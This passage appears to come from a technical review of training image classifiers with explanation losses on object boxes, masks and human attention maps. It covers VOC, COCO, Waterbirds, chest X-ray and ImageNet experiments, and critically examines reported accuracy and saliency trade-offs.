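With B = 2, weights that match the input closely (cos θ = 0.9) give 0.81 of the maximum output, and a poor match (cos θ = 0.3) gives only 0.09. A unit therefore needs weights that resemble the input pattern to produce a large output, and training shapes the weights that way. For any one image, each layer amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), and

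class scores = W(x) · x

A pixel's contribution to a class is its value times the matching entry of W(x), and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) built B-cos versions of ResNets, DenseNets, vision transformers and other backbones, with ImageNet accuracy similar to that of the ordinary versions.

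This is a stronger guarantee of fidelity than Grad-CAM offers. But W(x) depends on the image, so the map accounts for the score on this image and doesn't show what the score would be with a different background.

### Choosing which networks to report

Rao and colleagues fine-tuned each baseline from a network pretrained on ImageNet, trying three learning rates and keeping the checkpoint with the best F1 on the validation images. They then trained the baseline further with an explanation loss, for 50 passes over VOC and 10 over COCO.

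Rao and colleagues tried three values of λ for each combination of network, layer and loss. The values were 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.005 for the Energy loss and about a hundred times smaller for RRR*, presumably because RRR* adds up the penalties of all cells while L1 averages them. On VOC, 50 passes at each value give 150 candidate networks per combination. They scored the checkpoints on F1, EPG and IoU, kept the Pareto front and ran the test images through every network on it.

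This avoids a problem in the gender and scene experiments, where each method appears as a single point. If one method has higher accuracy and another has higher IoU, a different λ might reverse the order. When one loss's whole front is above another's, the difference cannot be due to the choice of λ.

Small gains over the baseline need more caution, though. The baseline is one network that did not get the extra training passes, while each front is the best of up to 150 networks. A fairer control would be the same extra training with λ = 0.

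### The price of a better map

These VOC results are for models trained with the Energy loss, with the maps taken at the input layer. The ordinary ResNet-50's best EPG score was 55.8 out of 100, at an F1 of 69.0%, and X-DNN's was 62.3, at an F1 of 68.9%. One B-cos network on the Pareto front had an EPG score of 71.7 at an F1 of 79.4%, and others had higher EPG scores but a lower F1.

Each network has a different kind of map, so these scores do not show that the B-cos network relied on objects more than the other two. Rao and colleagues describe the pixel-level maps of the ordinary network and X-DNN as noisy, and suggest that the noise makes these maps hard to optimise. Noise also puts saliency outside the box regardless of what the network relies on. At the final layer, where maps are coarser and smoother, all three networks improved on both EPG and IoU.

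Some networks improved in both explanation quality and accuracy. One X-DNN trained with the loss at the input layer gained 7.2 points in EPG score and 1.4 in F1, and another with the loss at the final layer gained 11.9 points in IoU and the same 1.4 in F1. Some ordinary ResNet-50 networks also improved on both when the loss was applied at the final layer. With so many candidate networks, a gain of 1.4 points is weak evidence that the masks themselves raised accuracy.

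Overall, F1 fell as the explanation scores rose. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to the networks relying less on useful context and on shortcuts that still work on the test images. For the paper's example heatmaps, they picked the network with the highest EPG score among those that lost at most 5 points of F1.

The Energy loss had the best trade-off between EPG and F1, and L1 had the best between IoU and F1. These results follow partly from how the losses are defined, since the Energy loss optimizes EPG directly and L1 favors saliency that fills the box, which also raises IoU. A more independent check used the object outlines available for some VOC test images. Training with the Energy loss placed a larger share of the saliency inside the box on the object itself than training with L1 did.

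Later work on birds suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from training the map to fill the box. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to identify bird species and averaged the results of three runs. An energy loss on the saliency map raised the EPG score from 0.788 to 0.866 and barely changed accuracy (74.7% against 74.9% for the baseline). A cross-entropy loss, which rewards a map for matching the whole box, scored higher on box overlap (0.769 against 0.651) but lowered accuracy to 73.7%.

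Rao and colleagues also tested two other backbones, DenseNet-121 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer. The Energy loss again improved EPG most, and L1 improved IoU most. They tested only B-cos versions of these backbones, with maps at the input layer, and only on VOC, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary DenseNets and transformers. The study did not include a VGG. In medical imaging, *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) reports better localisation in all four architectures tested, with mixed effects on classification.

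### Few boxes and loose boxes

Masks for only 25 images, 1% of the VOC training set, substantially changed the B-cos network's maps. The Energy loss raised the EPG score by up to 23.0 points and lowered F1 by only 0.3. The trade-off was much worse with the L1 loss, which raised IoU by 1.4 points and lowered F1 by 2.5. Rao and colleagues increased λ in these runs, by a factor of 100 for the Energy loss, so that the few masks would keep their influence. Masks for 10% of the images gave results close to those from masks for all of them.

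Rao and colleagues made the training boxes less precise by enlarging them by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results with the L1 loss got steadily worse, as expected, because L1 rewards filling the extra background. Results with the Energy loss barely changed, because the network could leave the added margin unused.

Training is slow when maps are computed at the input layer, because the backward pass must run through the whole network. Applying the loss at a deeper layer sped up training by 1.4 to 2.1 times, often with only a small drop in the EPG score of the input-level maps. This result is also relevant to fidelity, because the input-level maps improved even though the loss was not applied to them. Training had therefore changed more than the maps it optimised.

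### Waterbirds-100

Rao and colleagues also tested under distribution shift on Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. Its split comes from *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022). In the 4,795 training images, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background.

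In one task, the network had to name the type of bird, and the mask was the inside of the box. In the other, it had to name the background, and the mask was everything outside the box. Only 1% of the training images, about 48, had a box. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the B-cos network with maps at the input layer. The results with an explanation loss are averages over four runs.

| Training | Bird task, waterbirds on land | Bird task, all images | Background task, waterbirds on land | Background task, all images |
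|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.4 | 68.7 | 56.6 | 80.1 |
| Energy | 56.1 | 71.2 | 62.8 | 83.6 |
| L1 | 51.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 82.2 |

In the training images, "waterbird" and "water" label exactly the same photographs, so the baseline is effectively the same network whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. Whenever it is right about a waterbird on land in one task, it is wrong in the other, which is why its two figures for these images add up to 100. More labels of this kind could not distinguish the two tasks. The boxes provide the information needed to do so, and the same photographs then produce a better bird classifier or a better background classifier, depending on which side of the box the mask covers.

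In the bird task, the Energy loss barely changed accuracy on the combinations seen in training, which went from 99.4% to 99.2% for landbirds on land and from 96.5% to 96.6% for waterbirds on water. Nearly all of the change was in the combinations missing from training. The improvement there is good evidence that the network's behaviour changed, since a change to the saliency map alone would not have made it better at recognising birds on the wrong background.

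The correction was far from complete. In the bird task, accuracy on landbirds on water rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. That was worse than for waterbirds on land, which Rao and colleagues call the worst group. They describe the guidance as "soft" and show images on which the network still used the wrong cue.

The ordinary ResNet-50 gained the most on the bird task, even though the B-cos network had better maps. With the Energy loss at its final layer, its overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.1%, and its accuracy on landbirds on water from 39.6% to 56.1%. At the input layer, the same loss lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%, and its overall accuracy on the background task from 78.1% to 75.1%. Noisy maps are a plausible cause of these drops, because a penalty on a noisy map may miss the cue the network uses.

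Rao and colleagues removed images of birds on the wrong background from the original validation set before using it to choose checkpoints. This left only the combinations of bird and background seen in training, so the gains did not depend on knowing in advance how the test images would differ.

### A partial reproduction

A year later, Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work in *"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study*. By their count, the original study had 480 networks trained with an explanation loss on VOC and COCO. They trained 18 of these, once each and only on COCO, covering three versions of ResNet-50, two layers and three losses, with the middle value of λ for each loss. They could not test the IoU results because the thresholds were missing from the published code. Training with PPCE also failed.

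Most of the testable findings held up. The Energy loss gave the best EPG scores, and B-cos networks had the best maps both before and after training with it. The Energy loss was robust to enlarged boxes, while L1 networks began to fall below the baseline on both EPG and F1 once the boxes were 25% too large. The finding that every network improves at the final layer did not hold for RRR*, whose networks either did worse than the baseline on both scores or gained EPG but lost F1.

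On Waterbirds-100, Sauter and colleagues had to rewrite the code from the paper's description but got similar results. The Energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 40.5% to 55.0% in the bird task. The L1 loss was less reliable, lowering accuracy on that group from 59.5% to 57.2% in the background task, where Rao and colleagues had found a small gain.

The two studies disagree about which networks gain accuracy. Rao and colleagues found gains in both F1 and the explanation scores for the ordinary network and X-DNN, whereas Sauter and colleagues found them mainly for B-cos, where most combinations beat the baseline on both EPG and F1. Across all their networks, Sauter and colleagues also usually saw better maps but slightly lower F1. The studies may disagree because Rao and colleagues picked each baseline from three learning rates, while Sauter and colleagues trained only one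 baseline per network, and a weaker baseline is easier to beat. With single runs, the difference could also be due to chance. There is therefore no firm basis for saying that only one of these three designs gains accuracy from masks.

Sauter and colleagues also found a flaw in the EPG score, which had a correlation of 0.82 with box size across COCO images. This follows from the definition, since a box that covers 80% of the image captures 80% of a perfectly even saliency map. It is still fair to compare two networks' EPG scores on the same images, because the boxes are the same, but not to compare scores between VOC and COCO, because objects in COCO tend to be smaller.

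To correct for this, they divided the EPG score by the square root of the box's area, which reduced the correlation to 0.17. They then trained a B-cos network on VOC with a loss based on the corrected score. It had a higher F1 score and a lower EPG score than a network trained with the original Energy loss. But the correction also shrinks the explanation loss. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, it divides the EPG term by 100, which has the same effect as using a much smaller λ. A smaller λ would probably also raise F1 and lower EPG, so the experiment doesn't show whether the change came from correcting for box size or from weakening the explanation loss.

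On 100 COCO images with a single labelled object, even the best B-cos network had an average EPG score of 0.35, and only 16% of its positive saliency fell within the object's outline. When Sauter and colleagues trained the network with outlines on 8% of the VOC images, it did worse than with boxes on 8%. They suggest that the background inside a box may be useful context.

To see whether people need context too, Sauter and colleagues ran a survey with six pictures of real or toy cars. Participants first saw only the car, cut out along its box, and then the full photograph. After seeing the full photograph, they changed their answers 99 times, and 80% of these changes were from wrong to right. They named the object itself as the main basis for their decision only 24% of the time. A toy car and a real one can look the same up close, and the size of nearby objects may be what distinguishes them.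 An explanation loss with a box around the car would penalise a network for using that evidence. The researchers chose the six pictures because context seemed to matter in them, so the survey doesn't measure how often a classifier would face such a case.

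## Chest X-rays and the weight given to the explanation

A larger explanation weight λ should improve the saliency maps more but also put accuracy at greater risk. Rao and colleagues tried three values of λ for each loss, but they pooled the resulting networks into one Pareto front, so the front doesn't show each value's effect. In May 2026, Faruqui and Dubey tried four values of λ on seven medical tasks and compared accuracy at each. As λ grew, the typical network's accuracy stayed about the same, but a minority of networks became less accurate.

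### Seven diseases and 224 networks

The images came from VinDr-CXR, a public collection of more than 18,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. Faruqui and Dubey chose seven common ones: an enlarged heart, an enlarged aorta, fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion), thickening of the lungs' lining, collapsed lung tissue, lung opacity and consolidation. For each abnormality, they trained separate classifiers to predict whether it was present. They used roughly 1,000 to 3,000 X-rays with the abnormality and an equal number without it, so guessing would score 50%.

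The researchers used a pretrained DenseNet-121 as the backbone and trained all its layers for 60 passes over the data. They made Grad-CAM maps from the last convolutional layer and merged each image's boxes into one mask. The explanation loss applied only to X-rays with the disease, since the others had no box to compare with the map.

Faruqui and Dubey compared a baseline trained on the classification loss alone with seven versions that also had an explanation loss. They used four values of λ, the weight on the explanation loss (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Eight losses, four weights and seven diseases make 224 networks, which includes four baselines per disease even though λ has no effect on a baseline. If those four baselines were trained separately, the differences between them would show how much accuracy varies by chance, but Faruqui and Dubey don't report those differences.

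### The score behind the map

Grad-CAM takes the gradient of a single number, and the seven explanation losses differ only in which number they use. The classifier has two outputs, z₁ for "disease" and z₀ for "no disease", which are called logits. The standard softmax formula converts them into probabilities p₁ and p₀. One loss uses the difference d = z₁ − z₀, another uses its absolute value, and a third uses its square. Three more do the same with p₁ − p₀, and the last uses z₁ alone.

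The chain rule shows how these choices affect the map. For any score s that depends only on d, the gradient at each position of a feature map A is

∂s/∂A = s′(d) · ∂d/∂A

where s′(d), the slope of the score, is one number for the whole image. For the probability difference, this slope is 2p₀p₁. If d = 4, then p₁ is 0.982 and p₀ is 0.018, so the slope is about 0.035 and every cell of the map is 0.035 times as strong as with the logit difference. Faruqui and Dubey then rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, which cancels the factor. For the same network, the logit difference and the probability difference therefore give the same map.

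The absolute and squared versions match it too, but only when the network predicts "disease". When d is negative, their slope is negative, so the map highlights evidence against the disease instead of evidence for it. For example, if one cell contributes +2 to d and another contributes −3, the network predicts "no disease". The plain difference highlights the +2 cell, but the absolute difference highlights the −3 cell. Since the explanation loss covers only diseased patients, this happens whenever the network misses a case, and the loss then trains the network to place evidence against the disease inside the radiologist's box.

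Using z₁ alone has a different weakness. The network's answer depends only on d, so adding the same amount to both logits changes the z₁ map but not the answer. Training could lower the explanation loss this way without changing the evidence the network uses. This may be why z₁ alone did poorly on every measure of explanation quality.

Faruqui and Dubey found that the logit scores gave higher saliency precision than the probability scores, and that the squared logit difference gave the most consistent maps. They suggest that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, which makes the gradients smaller. But rescaling the map cancels this effect unless the values become extremely small. At a logit difference of d = 20, the slope of the probability difference is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the map could be distorted by rounding errors or by a small constant added to prevent division by zero. The advantage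 of logits may come from these numerical limits, or from chance, since each combination of disease, loss and λ was run only once.

### Accuracy as λ grows

At each value of λ, Faruqui and Dubey pooled 49 test accuracies, one for each combination of disease and explanation loss. The median barely changed between λ = 0.25 and λ = 1. The mean fell gradually, a change they call mild, and the spread widened.

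A falling mean with a stable median suggests that a few networks lost a lot of accuracy while most lost little or none. If 44 of the 49 networks stayed at 85% and the other five fell to 70%, the mean would drop by 1.5 points and the median would stay at 85%. A hospital that trains one network for one disease would worry mainly about the chance of getting one of those five.

It is unclear what the weaker networks have in common. Faruqui and Dubey suggest that some diseases are more sensitive to strong supervision, but the pooled figures don't separate the effect of the disease from the effect of the loss. Networks trained with the squared probability difference had lower and more scattered accuracy than those trained with the other explanation losses, so that loss may account for part of the decline. If so, choosing another loss would avoid some of the risk.

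These trends also don't show how accuracy changes relative to the baseline, because the comparison starts at λ = 0.25. The one direct comparison that Faruqui and Dubey describe is for pleural effusion, with the squared logit difference and λ = 0.25. The peak validation accuracy of the network trained this way was about 1% below the baseline's, and the two ended up at similar levels. This is a single pair of runs at the smallest weight, so it is weak evidence about how λ = 1 would affect accuracy. In *Learning With Explanations*, a master's thesis on the same line of work, Faruqui (2026) reports that localisation in the two-class tasks improved about three to seven times "without sacrificing predictive performance". That description fits the median better than the mean.

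### A precision score that fell

Faruqui and Dubey scored the saliency maps in three ways. All-saliency precision is essentially the EPG score. For top-saliency precision, they set the highest-valued half of the cells to 1 and the rest to 0, then calculated the share of the 1s that were inside the mask. Annotation coverage is the share of the radiologists' boxes in which at least 1% of the pixels are 1s.

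Their formula for the explanation loss uses the same 0-or-1 map:

L_exp = 1 − (1s inside the mask) / (all 1s)

This is exactly one minus top-saliency precision, so a larger λ should raise that precision. But on the test images, both top-saliency precision and coverage fell as λ rose. All-saliency precision rose at every step.

Faruqui and Dubey explain that a small λ leaves the maps broad, so their strongest parts are more likely to land in a box. That can explain the higher coverage but not the higher precision, because a perfectly even map has a precision of only 0.1 if the boxes fill a tenth of the image.

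The formula also gives gradient descent almost no signal, because its hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere. RES avoids this problem with its tanh curve. Faruqui and Dubey do not mention the problem, describe a substitute, or link to their code.

If they used the formula exactly as printed, λ had no effect, and all 224 networks were baselines that differed by chance. The steady rise in all-saliency precision makes this unlikely, so the code probably used a similar loss that does have a slope. Faruqui and Dubey's October 2026 follow-up, *Learning from the Right Regions*, uses such a loss, which discards cells below a threshold but keeps the actual saliency values of the others.

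A loss of that kind could produce all three trends. Take a map of eight cells in which two boxes cover one cell each, and keep the top four cells:

| Map | Cells in the boxes | Other cells | Top-saliency precision | All-saliency precision | Boxes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 2 of 2 |
| Concentrated | 1.0, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 1 of 2 |

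As in the experiment, going from the diffuse map to the concentrated one lowers top-saliency precision and coverage but raises all-saliency precision. The loss as printed would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, while a loss that keeps the actual values of the top four cells would fall from 0.46 to 0.23. Top-saliency precision falls in this example only because keeping half of the cells counts three faint ones as if they were strong.

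The choice of threshold may also explain why the October results show the opposite pattern, with top-saliency precision rising with all-saliency precision in all four networks. The threshold for those results was half of the map's maximum instead of its median. With that threshold, the diffuse map in the example keeps all eight cells and scores 0.25, while the concentrated map keeps one and scores 1.0.

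The accuracies in the May study are still measurements of real networks, but without knowing which penalty λ multiplied, other researchers can't assume that 0.25 or 1 would have the same effect on their own networks. Faruqui and Dubey also advise choosing a small λ for broad coverage and a large one for concentrated maps. The advice about coverage is plausible, but the fall in top-saliency precision is not good evidence that a large λ makes the strongest parts of the map less accurate.

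### One network for 14 abnormalities

The October study includes λ = 0, which fills one of the gaps in the May study. Its networks detect all 14 abnormalities at once, and the explanation loss compares each abnormality's map only with that abnormality's boxes. The researchers used 12,000 X-rays for training and 1,500 for testing. They trained each of four backbones once at each of 11 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

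The researchers backpropagated the explanation loss through the whole Grad-CAM calculation for EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network. For the three transformers, they treated the weights of the feature maps as constants, so the gradient of the loss passed only through the feature maps themselves.

The table gives the results at λ = 0 and λ = 1. Micro-F1 is the F1 score over all the yes-or-no decisions combined, and mean average precision measures how well the network ranks images for each abnormality.

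| Backbone | All-saliency precision | Micro-F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 | 0.621 → 0.666 |

A model that always answered no would get all 14 answers right on 70.7% of the test images, so this strict measure of accuracy is less useful here. By this measure, ViT-B/16 rose from 71.5% to 73.6% and ViT-B/32 fell from 73.0% to 72.4%.

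The maps improved far more than classification changed. Among the networks with an explanation loss, micro-F1 varied by about 0.02–0.04 between values of λ. The changes from the baseline are no larger, and each setting was run only once, so they could be chance. The clearest sign of harm was in ViT-B/32 at λ = 1, which found more of the abnormalities (recall rose from 0.594 to 0.688) but raised more false alarms (precision fell from 0.675 to 0.561).

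Most of the improvement in the maps came at the smallest weight. At λ = 0.1, EfficientNet-B1 reached an all-saliency precision of 0.553, which was about 85% of its total gain, and ViT-B/32 reached 0.422, higher than at λ = 1. If the loss in the May study behaved similarly, even the smallest λ it tested was above the level that gives most of the benefit, and the larger values mainly added risk.

### Other chest X-ray studies

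In a five-run experiment on a smaller dataset, supervision with masks had no clear effect on classification. Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a ViT-B to detect four conditions, using an official training set of 3,025 X-rays, and tested it on another 553. The network has an attention map for each disease, and the explanation loss decreases as that map overlaps more with the region that experts marked. With λ = 1, AUC rose from 88.1% to 88.4%, while F1 fell from 68.2% to 66.9%. Shu and colleagues interpret the lower F1 as a sign that strong agreement with human masks can reduce accuracy. But the F1 scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points for the baseline and 1.2 with masks, so the difference is within the noise.

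They also tested a loss that needs no masks and instead penalises the network when its attention maps for different diseases look alike. This raised AUC to 89.3%, and adding the masks did not change it. The masks may still have helped with yes-or-no decisions, since F1 was 69.4% with both losses and 67.6% without the masks. However, this gap is also about the size of the spread between runs.

The largest consistent gains come from an experiment with a flaw in its data. In *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia and normal. They also trained a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish masks outlining the lungs from the classifier's saliency maps. The classifier's explanation loss falls when the discriminator classifies a saliency map as a mask.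 On DenseNet-121, with λ = 0.5, F1 rose from 0.898 to 0.926, and the share of saliency inside the lungs rose from 0.675 to 0.730. F1 rose by 0.020 and 0.031 on two other standard backbones.

But Batchuluun and colleagues balanced the classes before splitting the data. The collection had only 1,345 X-rays of viral pneumonia, so they added 3,655 rotated, flipped, blurred or brightened copies to reach 5,000. Copies of the same X-ray could therefore end up in both the training and the test data. This affects the baseline too, so it doesn't necessarily create a false gain, but some of the measured accuracy may come from recognising patients seen in training. The discriminator receives the map without the X-ray, so it can learn what lungs usually look like but not whether a map fits a particular patient. For some of the X-rays that the classifier got wrong, its map had shrunk to a small part of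 the lung.

Medical results also suggest that masks help when labelled images are scarce. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses an explanation loss that compares Grad-CAM maps with regions marked by radiologists. It reports higher accuracy than ordinary few-shot training on brain scans and two sets of chest X-rays.

Most of these tests used images from the same collection as the training data, so a shortcut would still work. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interplay of Human-AI Alignment, Fairness, and Performance Trade-offs*, tested on X-rays from other collections. They trained a ViT-B to detect nodules and masses, fluid around the lungs, and fluid in the lungs (edema), and repeated each experiment five times. Networks trained with masks had higher accuracy, AUC, F1 and sensitivity on the new collections.

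Luo and colleagues varied the share of training data that had masks (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) rather than λ. The gap in AUC between patient groups, by sex and by age, narrowed up to 75% and widened again at 100%. They attribute the widening to constraining the network too much and warn that this can also hurt performance, so the amount of supervision needs tuning even when the test images come from elsewhere.

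## Human attention maps and object masks on ImageNet

ImageNet classifiers choose among 1,000 classes and learn from about 1.3 million labelled images, so masks can't help much by making up for scarce labels. Two experiments tried explanation supervision at this scale. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) trained networks to match maps of the image regions people find important and reported higher accuracy. In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) fine-tuned existing networks with object masks. Their networks usually became slightly less accurate on ImageNet and much more accurate on several distribution-shift tests.

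### Importance maps from a guessing game

Fel and colleagues took their maps from two online games, Clicktionary and ClickMe. In both, one player sees a photograph and selects the parts that matter for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a second player tries to name the object as quickly as possible. In the maps, a pixel's importance is the probability that a player selects it. Clicktionary covered 200 images, with people as both players. ClickMe covered 196,499 images and used a VGG-16 network as the second player.

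These maps are more restrictive than object outlines. People mostly selected the faces of animals and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, so a network that matches the maps has to ignore much of the object as well as the background.

Fel and colleagues scored each network by computing its input gradient for each image and taking the rank correlation with the human map. Maps from two random halves of the players correlated at only 0.66, so the researchers divided each network's correlation by 0.66. A raw correlation of 0.25 becomes an agreement score of 38%.

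### A trend across 84 networks

DenseNet-121 achieved that 38%, the best score among 84 existing networks. Among more accurate networks, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, scored only 22%. Fel and colleagues also scored the average of all the ClickMe maps, which is roughly a blob in the middle of the picture, and only 42 of the 84 networks beat it.

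This trend is little evidence of how an explanation loss would affect accuracy. Different people built the 84 networks, which vary in size, design and training data, and any of these differences could raise accuracy and lower agreement without either causing the other. BagNet-33 had the same 22% agreement as the ConvNeXt but was only 63.0% accurate. Measuring the effect of the loss requires training the same design with and without it.

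Noise in the maps could also explain part of the trend. Chefer and colleagues warn that input gradients are less stable in transformers than in convolutional networks, so a transformer could score badly because its map is noisy. Fel and colleagues found the same trend after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, so fine-grained noise probably doesn't explain all of it.

They also tested both people and the networks on whether a picture contained an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. The 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide. More accurate networks again made decisions less like people's. But a network's agreement with the Clicktionary maps correlated only weakly with how closely its decisions resembled people's (0.21, not statistically significant). The correlation was stronger for the ClickMe maps, at 0.51.

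### Comparing maps at several scales

The training method that Fel and colleagues propose is called the neural harmonizer. Its objective, apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, is

L = L_class + λ · Σᵢ ‖ z(Pᵢ(S))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(H))⁺ ‖

where S is the network's saliency map (the input gradient) and H is the human map. Pᵢ is the i-th level of a Gaussian pyramid, a stack of copies in which each copy is a blurred and shrunken version of the one before. The function z subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero.

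Suppose a row of four cells has human importance 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the network's saliency is 4, 8, 0 and 0. The network's saliency is in the right area, but its peak is one cell off. After standardising and dropping negative values, the human map is (1.51, 0.30, 0, 0) and the network's is (0.30, 1.51, 0, 0), so the penalty at this level is 1.71. If the next level averages neighbouring pairs, the maps become (0.6, 0) and (6, 0). These are identical once standardised, so the penalty is zero. A network that highlighted the two cells on the right would incur a penalty at both levels.

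The coarse levels are there because players' clicks are not accurate to the pixel. Standardising removes differences in overall strength, so the network cannot lower the penalty just by making all its gradients larger or smaller.

### Accuracy in each backbone

Fel and colleagues trained four backbones for 90 passes over ImageNet, applying the explanation loss only to images with a ClickMe map. They gave exact agreement scores for the ViT, which rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and reported a 4% gain in its accuracy. They described the improvements in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 as similar, and EfficientNet-B0's gain in accuracy as minimal.

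A follow-up, *Adversarial alignment* (2023), lists exact scores for harmonized networks but not for ordinary ones, so the ordinary VGG and ResNet scores below come from a machine-collected table, Wizwand's *Image Classification on ImageNet (Accuracy and Human Alignment)*. The ordinary ViT's accuracy is calculated from the reported gain.

| Backbone | λ | Accuracy, ordinary → harmonized (%) | Agreement, ordinary → harmonized (%) |
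|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2 | 71.3 → 69.3 | 35 → 61.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 76 → 77.17 | 33 → 45.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5 | about 72 → 75.7 | 28.7 → 72.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 20 | slightly lower → 77.51 | — → 52.3 |

The VGG row contradicts the 2022 account. *Model Zoo*, a list of reference scores from an image-classification toolbox, puts an ordinary VGG-16 at 71.62%, about two points above what the harmonized one appears to reach. Fel and colleagues report that a VGG-16 trained with their recipe but no explanation loss matched published accuracy, which suggests that a weak baseline doesn't explain the gap. The follow-up's VGG may also come from a different training run than the 2022 one. The exact figures suggest a drop in accuracy, though the networks compared come from different sources.

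ResNet-50's gain of about 1.2 points has the same weakness. Fel and colleagues also checked its baseline, but "matched published performance" is too vague a description for a gain this small.

Another follow-up, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), describes searching for the loss weights that gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet's validation images, which are also the usual test images. With 50,000 images, chance changes a score by only about 0.2 points, so picking the best of a few settings can't explain the ViT's gain. Because of this search, though, the accuracies in the table are for well-chosen weights and don't show how much a badly chosen weight would lower accuracy.

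*Adversarial alignment* trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny five times, with the weight on the loss, λ, ranging from 1 to 8. Accuracy stayed between 75.5% and 75.9%, while agreement peaked at 74.5% with λ = 3 and fell to 71.1% by λ = 8. There was no run at λ = 0, so these results don't show how adding the loss affects accuracy.

The ViT gained the most, but it started from a weak baseline. Chefer and colleagues tested DeiT-B, a transformer of the same size trained with a better recipe, and measured 80.8% accuracy on ImageNet without any masks. The harmonizer may have partly made up for poor training, in which case a well-trained transformer would gain less.

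### Did the harmonized networks change their behaviour?

The harmonized ViT recognized partly revealed objects more efficiently than the ordinary one, in a pattern closer to people's, although the loss never trained it on that task. Another kind of explanation, attention rollout, hardly changed. It traces how a transformer's attention passes information between parts of the image, and its correlation with the ClickMe maps was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. Fel and colleagues conclude that the loss affects how the network combines visual information and not where it directs attention. This is a reasonable reading given the behavioural result, but the attention maps alone would have suggested that training had failed.

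*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) tested harmonized networks on other tasks, in which people had learned from images. The networks' accuracy rose on average, but they did not consistently model people's behavior better.

Later work also found that networks' attention maps can resemble people's without training on human maps. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), the network closest to the ClickMe maps was a ResNet-50 trained to resist images altered to fool it. It captured about half of the variance in the human maps. The same paper suggests that larger networks have learned visual strategies that people can't easily use, which would explain the trend across the 84 networks without assuming that they rely on shortcuts. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026),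 which uses ClickMe as one of its tests, found the closest match to people when training was between purely classifying images and purely generating them.

### Fine-tuning with 1,500 masks

Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned seven transformers that were already well trained. The models came from three families: the original ViT, DeiT and AugReg (a ViT trained with more data augmentation and regularisation). The fine-tuning set had 1,500 images with masks, three from each of 500 classes, or about 0.1% of ImageNet's training set. They used another 414 images for validation.

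Their saliency map, called a relevance map, combines attention values with gradients. Let R be that map, scaled from 0 to 1, and S the object mask. With ⊙ meaning multiplication cell by cell and MSE the mean squared difference, the three terms are

L_bg = MSE(R ⊙ (1 − S), 0)

L_fg = MSE(R ⊙ S, 1)

L_conf = cross-entropy between the network's output and its own top answer

and the whole objective is

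L = 0.8 · (2 · L_bg + 0.3 · L_fg) + 0.2 · L_conf

The background term penalises relevance outside the object. The foreground term encourages relevance across the whole object, because some networks had relied on a few scattered pixels of it. Chefer and colleagues gave the foreground term a small weight so that a network could still concentrate on particular features.

The confidence term replaces the usual classification loss. It raises the network's confidence in whatever class it already predicts, right or wrong, so fine-tuning needs no class labels. The term is meant to keep the outputs close to the original ones. Without such a term, a network can satisfy the background term by setting the whole map to zero. Training with the background term alone reduced ViT-B's ImageNet accuracy from 81.5% to 66.0%.

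### ImageNet and the shifted tests

The fine-tuning used none of the shifted images. ImageNet-v2 is a new collection of photographs similar to the originals. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and ImageNet-R contains art, sculptures and other renditions. ObjectNet shows household objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. SI-Score contains synthetic images in which an object's location, rotation or size varies.

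The last two columns are averages over the seven networks, with the SI-Score averages calculated from the individual results.

| Test set | ViT-B accuracy, human masks (%) | Average change, human masks (points) | Average change, automatic masks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5 → 80.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 71.1 → 70.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
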